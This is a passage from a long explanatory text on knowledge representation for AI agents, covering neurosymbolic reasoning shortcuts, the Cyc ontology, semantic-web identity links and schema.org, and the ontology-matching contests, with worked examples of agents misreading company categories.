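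A single ordinary network usually cannot express this kind of doubt, because it treats the concepts as independent. If it sees something that is either a red light or a pedestrian and gives each a probability of 0.5, it implies a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that neither is present, in which case the car need not stop. Training pushes it away from this answer and towards false confidence in one concept. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, avoids the problem with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the others. According to Marconato and colleagues in the overview, it matches or improves on bears in how well its confidence reflects its errors. Neither method removes the shortcut, but both can reduce the number of labels needed by showing people which concepts to label first.

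### Pretrained models

A network that starts with no knowledge of pedestrians can learn about them only from the rules. A pretrained model has been trained on many captions and texts containing the word "pedestrian", some of which distinguish pedestrians from red lights. According to the overview, pretraining should therefore work somewhat like concept labels and training on several tasks. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) argues for using pretrained models in neurosymbolic systems, and attributes reasoning shortcuts to the usual practice of training a network through a fixed program.

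But pretraining does not guarantee good concepts. The overview cites studies in which vision-language models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. It also describes "symbol hallucinations", which can occur when a language model is asked to invent concepts and write a program for a task. The model's concepts are poorly grounded but still give accurate answers. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but no fixed set of rules causes it, so the counting formula does not apply. Researchers have not yet established whether pretrained models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense.

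In some newer systems, language models also write the rules. In *Concept-RuleNet*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier systems drew their concepts only from the names of the categories they predicted, which left the concepts weakly connected to the images. Their system first collects visual concepts from a sample of training images, and a language model then combines them into rules. For each new image, another model estimates how strongly each concept is present. Collecting concepts from images ties them more closely to the images, but the model that estimates their presence has learned its own concepts, which could also be wrong.

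A system that learns both its concepts and its rules has more ways to reach correct answers for the wrong reasons. According to the overview, training such a system with concept labels can produce accurate concepts but incorrect rules.

### What correct outcomes can show about an agent

Most language-model agents learn categories such as "customer" from text rather than through a company's rules, and the tests against WordNet suggest that models separate many everyday categories well. In the driving network, "pedestrian" is at first only the name of an output. An agent is therefore much less likely than the network to swap two ordinary categories completely, and the scores above do not show how often it would confuse them. An agent becomes more like the driving network if a company trains it further by rewarding it only for correct outcomes.

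Without such training, a mismatch can go unnoticed while the outcomes are correct. Suppose a company exempts both charities and schools from its service fee, and its agent treats schools as charities. Every waiver is correct, and a test that compares databases finds no errors. Then the company ends the exemption for schools. The agent keeps waiving their fees, which is now an error, even though neither the model nor its interpretation of "charity" has changed.

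More waivers under the old rule would not have exposed the problem, just as more pairs of 2 and 3 would not have corrected the digits. The company could have found it by asking the agent to classify some schools and charities and comparing its answers with staff labels. Such checks are most useful for categories that all the current rules treat alike, because confusing them does not change the ordinary results.

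## Cyc: common-sense concepts written by hand since 1984

Cyc (pronounced "syke", from "encyclopedia") is a hand-built ontology of common-sense knowledge, together with software that reasons from it. People wrote both its rules and its concepts, whereas the driving network had hand-written rules but learned what "pedestrian" covered. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in July 1984 at a research consortium in Texas, and developed it at his own company, Cycorp, from 1995. He died in August 2023.

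The expert systems of the early 1980s applied a specialist's rules to a narrow subject and tended to fail on questions outside it. Lenat thought they lacked the background knowledge that everyone shares, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments once people had entered enough of this knowledge by hand.

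### Writing a fact in CycL

Cycorp's staff write each fact or rule, called an assertion, in a logical language called CycL. The relation comes first, followed by the things it relates:

(capitalCity France Paris)

(isa BillClinton UnitedStatesPresident)

(genls Tree-ThePlant Plant)

The second line puts an individual in a category, and the third puts one category under another, so that every tree is a plant. CycL can also express rules with variables, statements about other statements, and what someone believes or hopes.

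Cyc represents concepts separately from the words that name them. *Mapping Ontologies into Cyc* (Reed and Lenat, 2002) explains that Ireland-TheNation and Ireland-TheIsland are separate terms. Cyc also has one term for the English word "bear" and others for its meanings, such as the animal and the act of carrying. A dictionary inside Cyc links the word to those meanings. Before Cyc can reason about a sentence, a person or program has to choose which concept each word means.

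The staff found facts to write down by looking in ordinary text for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". A reader knows that the horse's head is wet, because barns don't have heads. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. The staff recorded the underlying facts, such as "animals have heads", in as general a form as they could. Most assertions hold only by default, so Cyc can also store exceptions.

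Generalising saved Cyc's staff a great deal of work. They would have needed about 100 million separate rules to tell Cyc that no moose is a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they gave Cyc the biological classification and one rule, by which it assumes that two groups share no members unless one falls under the other.

Even so, Cyc was a very large project. Reed and Lenat counted more than 100,000 terms and a million hand-written assertions in 2002, by which time the project had cost about $60 million and taken about 600 person-years. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus gave totals of tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. Liu gives about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. If these figures are comparable, Cyc gained an average of about 1,700 assertions per person-year up to 2002 and about 20,000 afterwards. Better tools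 probably explain some of the increase, but the later assertions may also have been simpler.

### Microtheories: true in one context, false in another

Many facts hold only at a certain time, in a certain place or for certain people. Cyc therefore puts its assertions in microtheories, which are named contexts with their own assumptions. In the *Star Wars* microtheory, Cyc can name several Jedi, while in the real-world one it answers that there are none. A microtheory for 2023 assumes the date, so its assertions don't have to repeat it. Lenat and Marcus report about 10,000 named microtheories.

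Microtheories inherit from one another. The one for Canadian professional hockey inherits from those for hockey, Canadian sports and professional sports, among others. If T(m) is the set of assertions that hold in microtheory m, and m inherits from n, then:

T(n) ⊆ T(m)

Each T(m) must be free of contradictions, but the knowledge base as a whole need not be. One microtheory can contain an assertion and another its opposite, as long as neither inherits from the other. When a new assertion conflicts with an existing one, a software tool alerts the staff member entering it, who can then work out the context in which each is true.

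The ban applies only to assertions that allow no exceptions. Defaults can conflict within a microtheory, and Cyc then weighs the arguments on each side. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Fred is a Spaniard, which suggests that he speaks Spanish at home. But he lives in Vitoria, where most people in the example speak Basque, which suggests that he does too. Cyc gives the second argument priority because it is more specific.

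Suppose the invented company with the 90-day rule builds its ontology this way, with sales and billing microtheories that both inherit from a general one for the company. Harlow Ltd has signed an order but has not yet received an invoice.

| Microtheory | Assertion | Is Harlow a customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Every customer is a person or an organisation | Not settled |
| Sales | Anyone who has signed an order is a customer | Yes |
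| Billing | Nobody is a customer before receiving a first invoice | No |

Both departments can keep their own definitions, and Cyc can answer questions from either without contradicting itself. The company avoids some of the negotiation needed to agree on a single definition of Customer.

The disagreement returns when a task involves both departments. If the company adds a microtheory for refunds that inherits from both sales and billing, Harlow will be both a customer and not a customer there, which Cyc does not allow. Someone has to decide which definition applies to refunds.

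Someone also has to choose a context for each request. Suppose a sales manager who is covering for a colleague in billing asks an agent to email all customers about next month's invoices. The manager's job suggests the sales microtheory, but the subject of the email suggests billing. If the agent chooses sales, Harlow gets the email even though it has never received an invoice. Every step of Cyc's reasoning would be valid, but the query would still be a silent semantic error. Cyc has rules for reasoning about contexts, but they can help only if they cover the relevant facts, such as who is covering for whom.

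The company could instead follow Cyc's treatment of Ireland. All microtheories share one set of terms, so the company's staff could define Customer-Sales and Customer-Billing as separate categories. That may be better when two departments mean different things, because a single report can then use both. The agent would then have to choose a term instead of a context.

### A chemistry exam with translated questions

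Project Halo tested whether systems using hand-built knowledge could answer exam questions that their builders had never seen. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, ran the pilot, which began in 2002. Cycorp and two other teams, led by SRI International and Ontoprise, had four months to encode 70 pages of an introductory college chemistry textbook. Vulcan then kept the systems on its own servers and set 100 new questions, half multiple-choice and half longer. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations.

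All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of the professors' marks for correctness were above 40 per cent, comparable to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale. Human candidates averaged 2.82. SRI scored slightly higher than Ontoprise, which scored slightly higher than Cycorp. Cycorp lost some marks because of how its system answered multiple-choice questions. When the system could not prove one option right, it tried to rule out the others, and it sometimes submitted several options, which earned no marks.

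Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others, but the team could not show any measurable advantage from the additional knowledge. The knowledge base's size partly explains why the system was so slow. In a later run with improved versions, Ontoprise's system took 9 minutes, SRI's 30 minutes and Cycorp's about 27 hours. Some of Cyc's explanations were more than 16 pages long, and the professors complained that trivial steps obscured the important chemistry.

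The teams also analysed every lost mark. A common problem was that the ontology's builders had entered something incorrect, left out an assumption or described the chemistry at the wrong level of generality. SRI had asked four chemists to condense the textbook pages into a 35-page summary before its engineers encoded the material. The other two teams had relied on their own engineers, and later said they would use chemists if they did it again.

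Missing reasoning methods caused other failures. One question was about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. All three systems had some of the relevant knowledge but no method for working out the difference.

After seeing the exam, the teams spent two weeks translating the questions from English into their systems' formal languages, mapping the words to categories by hand. A committee checked that the translations neither added nor omitted anything important. Only Ontoprise tested whether a different translation would have changed the results, and it did so for just two questions, where both translations got similar answers. The scores therefore measure how well the systems reasoned after people had settled what each question meant.

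Web searches don't come with such a translation. *Experiences Using the ResearchCyc Upper Level Ontology* (Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, 2007) describes problems in applying ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers, to web queries. A query may be only a few words long, which gives software little context for choosing among the meanings of a word like "bear".

Formal checks catch some of these errors. In a project for US Army intelligence, Reed and Lenat had Cyc import records that another program had extracted from documents. One record gave "Algerian" as the name of a place, but Cyc's parser interpreted the word as an Algerian person. Cyc rejected the resulting statement because it could prove that no person is a country. The parser also reduced "car full of explosives" to a car, dropping the words an intelligence analyst most needs. Formal checks don't catch this error, because calling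 something a car breaks no rule of the ontology.

### Doctors' words at the Cleveland Clinic

At the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital and research centre, Cyc had to handle users' own wording. Doctors there often need lists of past patients who meet complicated conditions. They used to describe what they wanted to a medically trained colleague, who would ask what they meant by a term such as "isolated procedure" and then pass the request to a database specialist. This process took about a month on average.

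*Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes the system that Cycorp and the clinic built to speed this up. A doctor types a question in English, and Cyc picks out the terms it recognizes. It then suggests query fragments in English, with blanks to fill in, and the doctor selects the ones that match the question. Cyc combines them, using common-sense knowledge to rule out impossible combinations, such as one in which the patient is also the surgeon. It shows the doctor the combined query in English, then sends it to the databases.

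The databases often store something other than what the doctor asks for, and Cyc has to bridge the gap.

| Doctor's phrase | What the database holds | What Cyc needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| "Mild valve regurgitation" | The code "valve_regurg 1+" | What the code means |
| "Pericardial aortic valve" | The model number 9000IDE | That this model is a valve of that kind |
| "Left atrial enlargement" | The diameter of the left atrium | The threshold: 4.2 cm for men, 3.8 cm for women |
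| "Isolated" bypass operation | Basic facts about each operation | Which facts make an operation isolated |

The thresholds are specific to the clinic. Cycorp's engineers worked with its doctors to define "enlarged" precisely, and for women it meant more than 3.8 cm.

Some requests were ambiguous even when every word was clear. In "patients with x less than 30 days after y in 2009", the year could apply to either x or y. The system draws the possible readings on a timeline, which makes the difference easier to see.

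Lenat and colleagues, who built the system, reported that most queries took 5 to 50 minutes, compared with one to ten weeks before. They also reported that by 2010 the clinic was running more than 2,000 queries a week, although many of these were automatic repeats for internal checks and outside reports. These figures don't show how accurate the system was. Measuring accuracy would require counting the patients it wrongly included or left out. The clinic was still working with Cyc in 2016, when MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described a similar effort to find patients for clinical studies through Lucid, a company set up to sell Cyc's technology.

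### Did hand-coding fail?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. The breakthroughs Lenat repeatedly predicted never came, there is no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. The machine learning researcher Richard Sutton had argued more generally, in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but that search and learning, general methods that can use ever more computing power, eventually do better. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition.

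Cyc fell short of Lenat's original plan. By his account, the staff were still checking every assertion by hand in 2023, almost forty years after the project began. Lenat and Marcus also concede that Cyc's knowledge often isn't broad enough and that chatbots handle language better. Meanwhile, language models have learned from text many of the everyday categories that Cycorp's staff wrote by hand.

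People who worked on Cyc rate its influence more highly. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the project, credits Cyc with widely used techniques, including ways to represent context.

There is less agreement on whether the common-sense knowledge was useful in practice. Lenat and colleagues found that each query at the Cleveland Clinic used hundreds of assertions that were already in Cyc before the project began. But they didn't test a version without those assertions, so they didn't show that the queries needed them. Project Halo compared Cyc with much smaller knowledge bases, which did slightly better on a chemistry exam, though such an exam may need less common sense than a doctor's question.

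Sutton's argument applies less well to local definitions. More computing power won't reveal a rule like the 90-day one, because a company chose it and has to supply it.

Lenat and Marcus propose combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's statements, explain its conclusions and generate common-sense facts for its training, while the model could translate English into CycL. In the one translation they report, OpenAI's GPT-3 was given a question asking whether "you" touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain date. The result looked convincing at first, but it represented the date as touching the object, used several relations incorrectly and left out "you".

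A formal check could catch the first mistake if the ontology allows only physical things to touch. It would be less likely to catch the missing "you", because asking whether anyone touched the object is also valid. GPT-3 is several generations old, so this single example is weak evidence of how well current models would translate. Fabric IQ's NL2Ontology component already does a similar job for company ontologies.

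Lenat and Marcus also suggest a way to train the translator. Cyc can already turn CycL into rather stilted English, so the model could be trained to translate that English back into CycL, with the original assertion as the correct answer. A company could use the same method to test an agent on the company's ontology without labelling any examples. But the test would probably be too easy, because the generated English follows the ontology's categories, whereas a billing manager writes "active customers" without defining the term.

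### From Cyc to a company's ontology

A company doesn't need an ontology of everything, so Cyc's failure to reach general intelligence does not mean a company's project will fail. The Cleveland Clinic's extensions are a better guide to the work involved. To cover cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart, Cycorp was adding about 500 concepts and 6,500 assertions. About half of the assertions recorded what doctors call the concepts and which standard medical codes match them. A language model can already interpret many common medical terms, which should reduce that part of the work, but someone still has to write down the meanings particular to one hospital.

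The work also continues after the first version. Reed and Lenat describe how Cycorp linked more than 10,000 categories from the Open Directory, a large public catalogue of websites, to Cyc's terms. The directory's editors kept reorganising the categories without preserving their identification codes, and Cycorp removed the links because repairing them took too much work. A company that connects its ontology to a supplier's product catalogue could have the same problem.

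The clinic's experience is less informative about an agent that acts alone. A doctor chose the fragments of each query and could stop it after seeing the first results, and the queries only read patients' records. With an agent, the language model may make those choices itself and then change the records it selected. The clinic's results also don't show whether a model would choose the right microtheory. The company in the example could test this by sending an agent the same request about "customers" from sales and from billing, and checking whether Harlow appears only in the sales list.

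## The semantic web: shared identifiers that did not mean the same thing

Cyc's assertions came from one organisation, whose staff could agree on what each term meant. The semantic web was an attempt to gather machine-readable knowledge from everyone who publishes on the web. Each publisher would describe its own data and link its terms to those of other publishers, and programs would reason across the combined data.

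*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) introduced the idea to a wide audience with a story about two siblings, Lucy and Pete, whose mother needs regular physiotherapy. Lucy's software agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the mother's insurance covers, and compares their free appointments with the family's diaries. The agent can use a clinic's web page without understanding English because the clinic's office manager has labelled the page with terms from shared ontologies.

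The article also describes a task that goes wrong. A business hires a clown company to deliver balloons to its customers on their birthdays, and the company copies the addresses from the business's database. Those are billing addresses, many of them post office boxes, so clowns go to post offices instead of customers' homes. Both companies' databases have a field called "address", but the clown company isn't told that the two fields mean different things. This is a missing definition, in the sense used for the billing agent.

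Berners-Lee and his co-authors proposed giving each concept its own identifier, so that a program could not confuse a billing address with a street address. A service could then convert billing addresses into street addresses by removing the post office boxes.

### Triples, identifiers and OWL

The basic format is RDF, the Resource Description Framework, a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). RDF breaks information into triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object:

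Dr Hartman – works at – Hartman and Strauss clinic

Hartman and Strauss clinic – offers – physiotherapy

The object of the first triple is the subject of the second, so a program can combine the two and find that Dr Hartman works at a clinic offering physiotherapy. Real data uses identifiers, which usually look like web addresses, instead of names. Anyone with a website can create identifiers using its address, so two people will not create the same one by accident.

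These identifiers, called IRIs, are global, but their meanings are not fixed. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) states that RDF "is agnostic about what the IRI represents". Meaning comes from a vocabulary, which is a published set of terms with descriptions, and from the habits of its users. RDF therefore prevents two people from accidentally using one identifier for different things, but they can still read the same description differently.

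OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adds logic for stating that two categories have no members in common, that a thing has at most one value for some property, or that one ontology's "zip code" is equivalent to another's "postal code". Researchers have also built software to find such correspondences between ontologies automatically.

### When a missing fact counts as false

Lucy's agent first proposes a hospital across town, so Pete has his agent repeat the search with stricter preferences. That search finds a much closer clinic, but the clinic is not on the insurer's list of physiotherapists. Pete's agent reports this and adds that it has verified the clinic's insurance status by other means.

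A typical company database would not have led to that booking. Companies usually treat their own records as complete, so a query for covered physiotherapists returns the clinics on the list, and every other clinic counts as not covered. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may simply be one that nobody has published yet:

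Closed world: not listed, so not covered

Open world: not listed, so unknown

Pete's agent drops the clinic under the first rule, which may leave the family with the hospital across town. It has a reason to keep looking under the second. Which rule is better depends on the task. An agent searching the web would be wrong to assume it has seen everything, but a billing manager who asks for "customers with no overdue invoices" needs an answer, and open-world reasoning cannot give one until someone states that the list of invoices is complete.

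OWL also allows one thing to have several names, so a rule can have a different effect in OWL than in a database. Suppose a company states that every account has at most one billing contact, but its data lists two for the same account, Ana Ruiz and Tom Beck. A database that enforces the rule rejects the second contact. An OWL reasoner instead infers, falsely, that Ana Ruiz and Tom Beck are the same person, unless someone has told it that they are different people.

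### How one wrong link spreads

In OWL, the usual way to state that two identifiers name the same thing is a link called owl:sameAs. Publishers need such links because each creates its own identifiers. A library, an encyclopedia and a museum may each have a different identifier for Leonardo da Vinci, and a program can combine their information only if it has a record that all three refer to him.

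Identity has strict logical properties. It is symmetric, so if a is b, then b is a. It is also transitive:

if a = b and b = c, then a = c

And whatever is true of a thing is true of it under every name:

if a = b and P(a), then P(b)

A program that applies these rules groups identifiers into clusters and treats all the identifiers in a cluster as names for the same thing. Suppose that 40 identifiers correctly name one company and 60 name another with a similar name. If someone links an identifier from the first group to one from the second, the program merges the two clusters. That wrong link produces 40 × 60 = 2,400 false matches between identifiers, and the program attributes each company's address, directors and debts to the other.

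Long chains often contain an error even when most links are right. If each link is correct 97 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the probability that a chain of ten has no errors is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. For a chain of twenty, it is about 54 per cent.

### How many of the links were right?

Halpin, Hayes and colleagues (2010), in *When owl:sameAs Isn't the Same*, drew a random sample of 250 owl:sameAs links from public data, and three judges decided whether the two identifiers in each link named the same thing. On average, the judges accepted 51 per cent of the links.

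The three judges behind that average disagreed widely. One accepted 73 of the links (29 per cent), another 132 (53 per cent) and the third 181 (72 per cent). The study is evidence that people who look at the same two descriptions can disagree about whether they describe one thing, even though the logical definition of identity allows no degrees. This disagreement also makes the study poor evidence that half of all links were wrong. Hogan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012), who also checked a sample by hand, estimated that only about 3 per cent of links were wrong.

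Halpin and colleagues give an example of a doubtful link that a careful person could make. DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, linked its identifier for sodium to the one in OpenCyc, a free version of Cyc. OpenCyc's sodium was the pure element with a fixed number of neutrons, while DBpedia's included unstable isotopes with different numbers of neutrons. This boundary mismatch is harmless in a search for articles about sodium, but a program that copies the number of neutrons across the link will record a false value for the unstable isotopes.

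Eight years later, in *sameAs.cc*, Beek, Raad and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of merging linked identifiers. They collected about 559 million owl:sameAs statements covering some 180 million identifiers, and worked out every identity that followed from them. This produced about 49 million clusters, averaging fewer than four identifiers each. The largest had 177,794 members, including identifiers for Albert Einstein, the countries of the world, and the empty string. Taken literally, the links in that cluster imply almost 16 billion pairs of identical things.

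Most clusters were small, so a typical identifier was not merged with Einstein's. But a program that follows the links cannot tell from the logic alone whether a cluster wrongly merges different things. It treats the links as part of its ontology, so when they are faulty, it derives more errors the more faithfully it applies the logic.

Contradictions can reveal wrong links. If an ontology has a rule that no person is a country, then a cluster that contains both Einstein and France must include a mistake, though the contradiction does not show which link to remove. The method also works only if someone has written the relevant rule, and it cannot detect that two different companies have been linked by mistake, because no rule prevents one company from having two names.

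In *Detecting Erroneous Identity Links on the Web Using Network Metrics* (2018), Raad, Beek and colleagues used only the pattern of links to find wrong identity links. Identifiers that really name one thing tend to have many links among them, because several publishers have connected them independently. A wrong link is more often the only link between two dense groups. Their method divides each cluster into such groups and gives every link an error score, with higher scores for links between sparsely connected groups. It needs no description of the things themselves, but it gives little help with a cluster of two or three identifiers, where a correct link is also the only one.

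A publisher can also make a weaker claim using SKOS, a W3C vocabulary for library subject headings and similar lists. Its "close match" relation is not transitive, so errors do not pass along a chain of matches. An agent that finds a close match still has to decide whether it is close enough for the task.

### Schema.org: few shared terms and forgiving readers

Schema.org has spread much further than the full semantic web because it requires less of publishers. Bing, Google and Yahoo launched it in 2011 as a single vocabulary for describing the contents of web pages, such as products, events and people. Ramanathan Guha, one of its creators, had earlier worked on Cyc.

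In the 2000s, search engines began adding details such as recipe times to their results, and each recommended its own vocabularies. *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* (Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, 2015) reports that most site owners were confused and added no labels, and those who did often made mistakes. Schema.org put the burden on the companies that read the data, because there were far fewer of them than publishers. It started with 297 categories and 187 relations, and it did not require sites to use anyone else's identifiers for people or places. For example, a music site can label someone as a musician and give a name and birth date, and the search engine works out who that is.

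Guha and colleagues also report that nobody reads long specifications and that most developers copy an example and edit it. Human developers can therefore miss definitions too. A developer who copies the markup for a product may never see the sentence that says what counts as a product.

Schema.org also has a sameAs property, but it means something different from OWL's. It points to a well-known page about a thing, such as a musician's Wikipedia article, to help a reader identify the thing. A program that confused the two properties would conclude that the musician is a web page. Few sites used Schema.org's sameAs in 2015.

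Adoption has been rapid. In the 2015 article, 31 per cent of a sample of 10 billion pages carried schema.org markup, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. In Web Data Commons data announced by Brinkmann (2025), 51 per cent of 2.4 billion pages collected in October 2024 carried structured data of some kind, compared with 5.7 per cent in the project's first survey in 2010. Schema.org was the most popular vocabulary in the two main formats. The number of websites using it to describe products rose from 581,000 in 2017 to 3.3 million.

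In June 2026, Google and the schema.org community published the first counts from Google's own web index, which *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) says they will update monthly. The counts show how unevenly people use the vocabulary. PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026) gives these totals for May 2026:

| Number of domains using the category | Categories |
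|---|---|
| More than 10 million | 12 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 35 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 39 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 151 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 236 |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 485 |

The bottom row contains half of the 958 categories and 82 per cent of the 4,587 properties. A rarely used term is not necessarily a failure, since few websites have any reason to describe a medical procedure. Several of the 12 most common categories, such as WebPage and BreadcrumbList, describe the layout of a site. PPC Land attributes their spread to publishing software that adds them automatically. When software adds these categories, the site's owner makes no decision about their meaning.

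The counts also don't show whether a site used a term correctly. *About Usage Statistics*, the dataset's documentation, explains that a domain counts once for each term it uses, however many pages carry the term. More domains use Article than NewsArticle, and PPC Land suggests that publishers often choose the broader term for news. If so, the gap reflects a difference in level of detail, but it could equally arise because most websites that publish articles don't publish news. Determining the cause would require reading the pages.

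In *Heuristics for Fixing Common Errors in Deployed schema.org Microdata*, Meusel and Paulheim (2015) analysed mistakes in schema.org markup from more than 250 million pages. They considered it unrealistic to expect clean data from publishers, and proposed rules that users of the data could apply to repair it. Such rules work for errors of form, like a misspelt term, but they would not change a price that a shop had entered before tax, because the price field is correctly filled in.

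### Doctorow's objections

The novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow predicted much of this before schema.org existed. In *Metacrap*, Doctorow (2001) called complete and reliable metadata (data that describes other data) a pipe dream, for seven reasons. People lie, are lazy, are careless, and describe themselves badly. Classification schemes are not neutral, any standard measure favours whoever scores well on it, and there is more than one way to describe a thing.

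Half of the pages in the 2024 survey carried structured data, so he was wrong that no amount of convenience would overcome laziness. Publishing software added much of that data, and search engines listed pages that had it more prominently. His point about carelessness has held up better, as the need for repair rules shows.

The usage counts suggest that sites label what brings a reward, though they don't measure how many sites lie. More than a million domains use FAQPage, a category that for a time could earn a site extra space in Google's results. Berners-Lee and his co-authors had expected agents to be sceptical and to check digital signatures that prove who made a statement. Checking a signature would expose a forged invoice, but a real shop could still sign exaggerated claims about its own ratings.

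To argue that schemas are not neutral, Doctorow imagined manufacturers trying to agree on how to describe washing machines. A maker of small, efficient machines would put energy use first, while a maker of elaborate ones would put colour and features first. Schema.org's sponsoring companies initially settled such conflicts themselves rather than by consensus. Guha and colleagues write that the companies made most of the first year's decisions in private. The companies later opened the process and sometimes let fields with different needs keep their own approaches. For example, libraries and online shops describe editions and copies of mass-produced items differently.

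Doctorow still thought metadata was useful for "rough assumptions". He put more trust in evidence that people leave unintentionally, such as the links between pages that Google counts, than in labels they write to attract attention. Search engines came to use schema.org in a similar way, as one source of evidence among several.

### Shirky's objections and the replies

In *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview* (2003), Clay Shirky, who writes about the social effects of the internet, called the semantic web a machine for creating syllogisms and doubted that real data could support such tidy deductions. He asked how a program could know whether one database's "John Smith" is another's "John Q. Smith".

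The writer Paul Ford replied that the semantic web existed to deal with this problem. In *A Response to Clay Shirky's “The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview”* (Ftrain, 2003), he explained that each John Smith would get a unique identifier and that OWL could state which identifiers were synonyms. Ford and a friend could already merge their websites' pages about Italy if both used the same list of countries.

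Both were partly right. OWL can state that two identifiers name the same John Smith, but someone still has to find out whether they do, and the owl:sameAs studies show how often this is difficult. Ford's example worked because two people who knew each other had agreed to use one list.

Dan Brickley, who later became schema.org's main coordinator, replied differently. In a message quoted by Newman (2003), he said the semantic web's rules were "the icing on the cake" and the goal was to put data on the web. Schema.org largely followed that plan. Its designers did not assume that readers would apply formal rules to the data.

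Shirky (2005), in *Ontology is Overrated*, argued that anyone who designs categories in advance has to guess what people mean and predict the future. Someone who merges "movies", "film" and "cinema" in a thesaurus assumes that people who choose different words mean the same thing, and they may not. A librarian who files a book about Dresden under "East Germany" is predicting that East Germany will continue to exist.

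Shirky expected free-form tags to take over. On the bookmarking site del.icio.us, users labelled links with any words they liked, and the site could show that many people who used the tag "Mac" also used "OSX", without deciding whether the two were synonyms. Instead, del.icio.us faded, and a centrally managed vocabulary spread to millions of sites. But Shirky was right that search would displace the hand-built web directories. Yahoo closed its directory in 2014, and the Open Directory, which Cycorp had failed to link to because of its reorganisations, closed in 2017.

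Shirky also argued that unique identifiers make it unnecessary to agree on categories. The Library of Congress could add his books using their ISBNs, the standard numbers publishers print on them, and ignore how he had arranged his shelves. He thought web addresses would extend this to everything. But ISBNs work because publishers assign them under a common system, and web identifiers have no such system. The nearest equivalent in schema.org's product data is often the sku, a shop's own stock number. According to Brinkmann, the share of product-labelling sites that use it rose from 21 to 60 per cent in five years. Two shops can use the same stock number for different goods, much as two organisations on one ServiceNow system each had an incident INC0000004.

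Shirky's most lasting contribution may be his list of conditions under which categories work: the collection is small, its items are stable and have clear edges, an authority can settle disputes, and the users are trained. He used the list to argue against organising the web this way, but by the same test a company is a much better place for an ontology. It has fewer records, it can train its staff, and its management can decide what "active customer" means, just as the US government can decide that a sports utility vehicle is a light truck. Unclear edges remain a problem, as the annual subscribers showed. So does the need to predict the future, which Shirky called fortune-telling, because the company may introduce a new kind of plan next year.

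### From reading data to acting on it

The 2001 article also predicted that services would publish descriptions of what they could do, so that an agent could find and use one without a programmer's help. Researchers developed this idea as semantic web services. OWL-S, a 2004 proposal, described a service by its inputs, its outputs, the conditions that must hold beforehand and its effects on the world. The last two matter most to an agent that changes records. The ServiceNow agent had the inputs for assigning an asset and received the output, but it had no information that assigning a fourth asset would lower the user's clearance.

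OWL-S never spread widely. Schema.org's action categories did, but the two in the most widely used group, SearchAction and ReadAction, describe searching a site and reading a page. Neither action changes anything, so a mistaken description leads to little more than a wasted click.

Search engines can tolerate wrong markup for the same reason. If one result in ten misstates a clinic's services, a person looking for physiotherapy skips it and chooses another. *Structured data*, by HTTP Archive, which tracks how websites are built, still listed search engines as a primary consumer of structured data in 2024. Email assistants already go further and act on markup. In one of Guha's examples, Google uses markup in a restaurant's confirmation email to remind the diner when to leave. A wrong time could make someone miss dinner, though the diner can still check the email.

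An agent that orders parts needs more accurate identity links than a search tool does. Suppose 97 per cent of the links between a company's catalogue and its suppliers' catalogues are right, which would be excellent for search. If the agent places 1,000 automatic orders, each using a different link, about 30 will be for the wrong part. Each wrong part will still have a valid identifier and come from a supplier that sells it. The company could let the agent use the links freely to suggest parts, but require a second piece of evidence, such as the manufacturer's part number, before it places an order.

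## The ontology-matching contests: how well can software map one set of categories onto another?

Ontology matching is the task of finding relations across whole ontologies, mainly between their categories. For example, when one company buys another, it gains a second ontology of much the same business. One ontology has the category Customer, the other has Client, and an agent that works with both ontologies needs to know how these categories relate. The semantic web's owl:sameAs links, by contrast, connect individual things.

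A matching program takes two ontologies and returns a list of correspondences. A correspondence states that a category in one ontology equals, contains or falls under a category in the other, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1:

(Customer, Client, equal, 0.92)

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run contests between such programs since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 systems and 12 groups of tests, called tracks. The organisers compare each program's list of correspondences with a reference list and calculate precision, recall and the F-measure, which is the F1 score used earlier for the billing accounts. Here the scores count correspondences rather than records, so a wrong match lowers the score by the same amount whether the category has two members or a million.

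### Where the right answers come from

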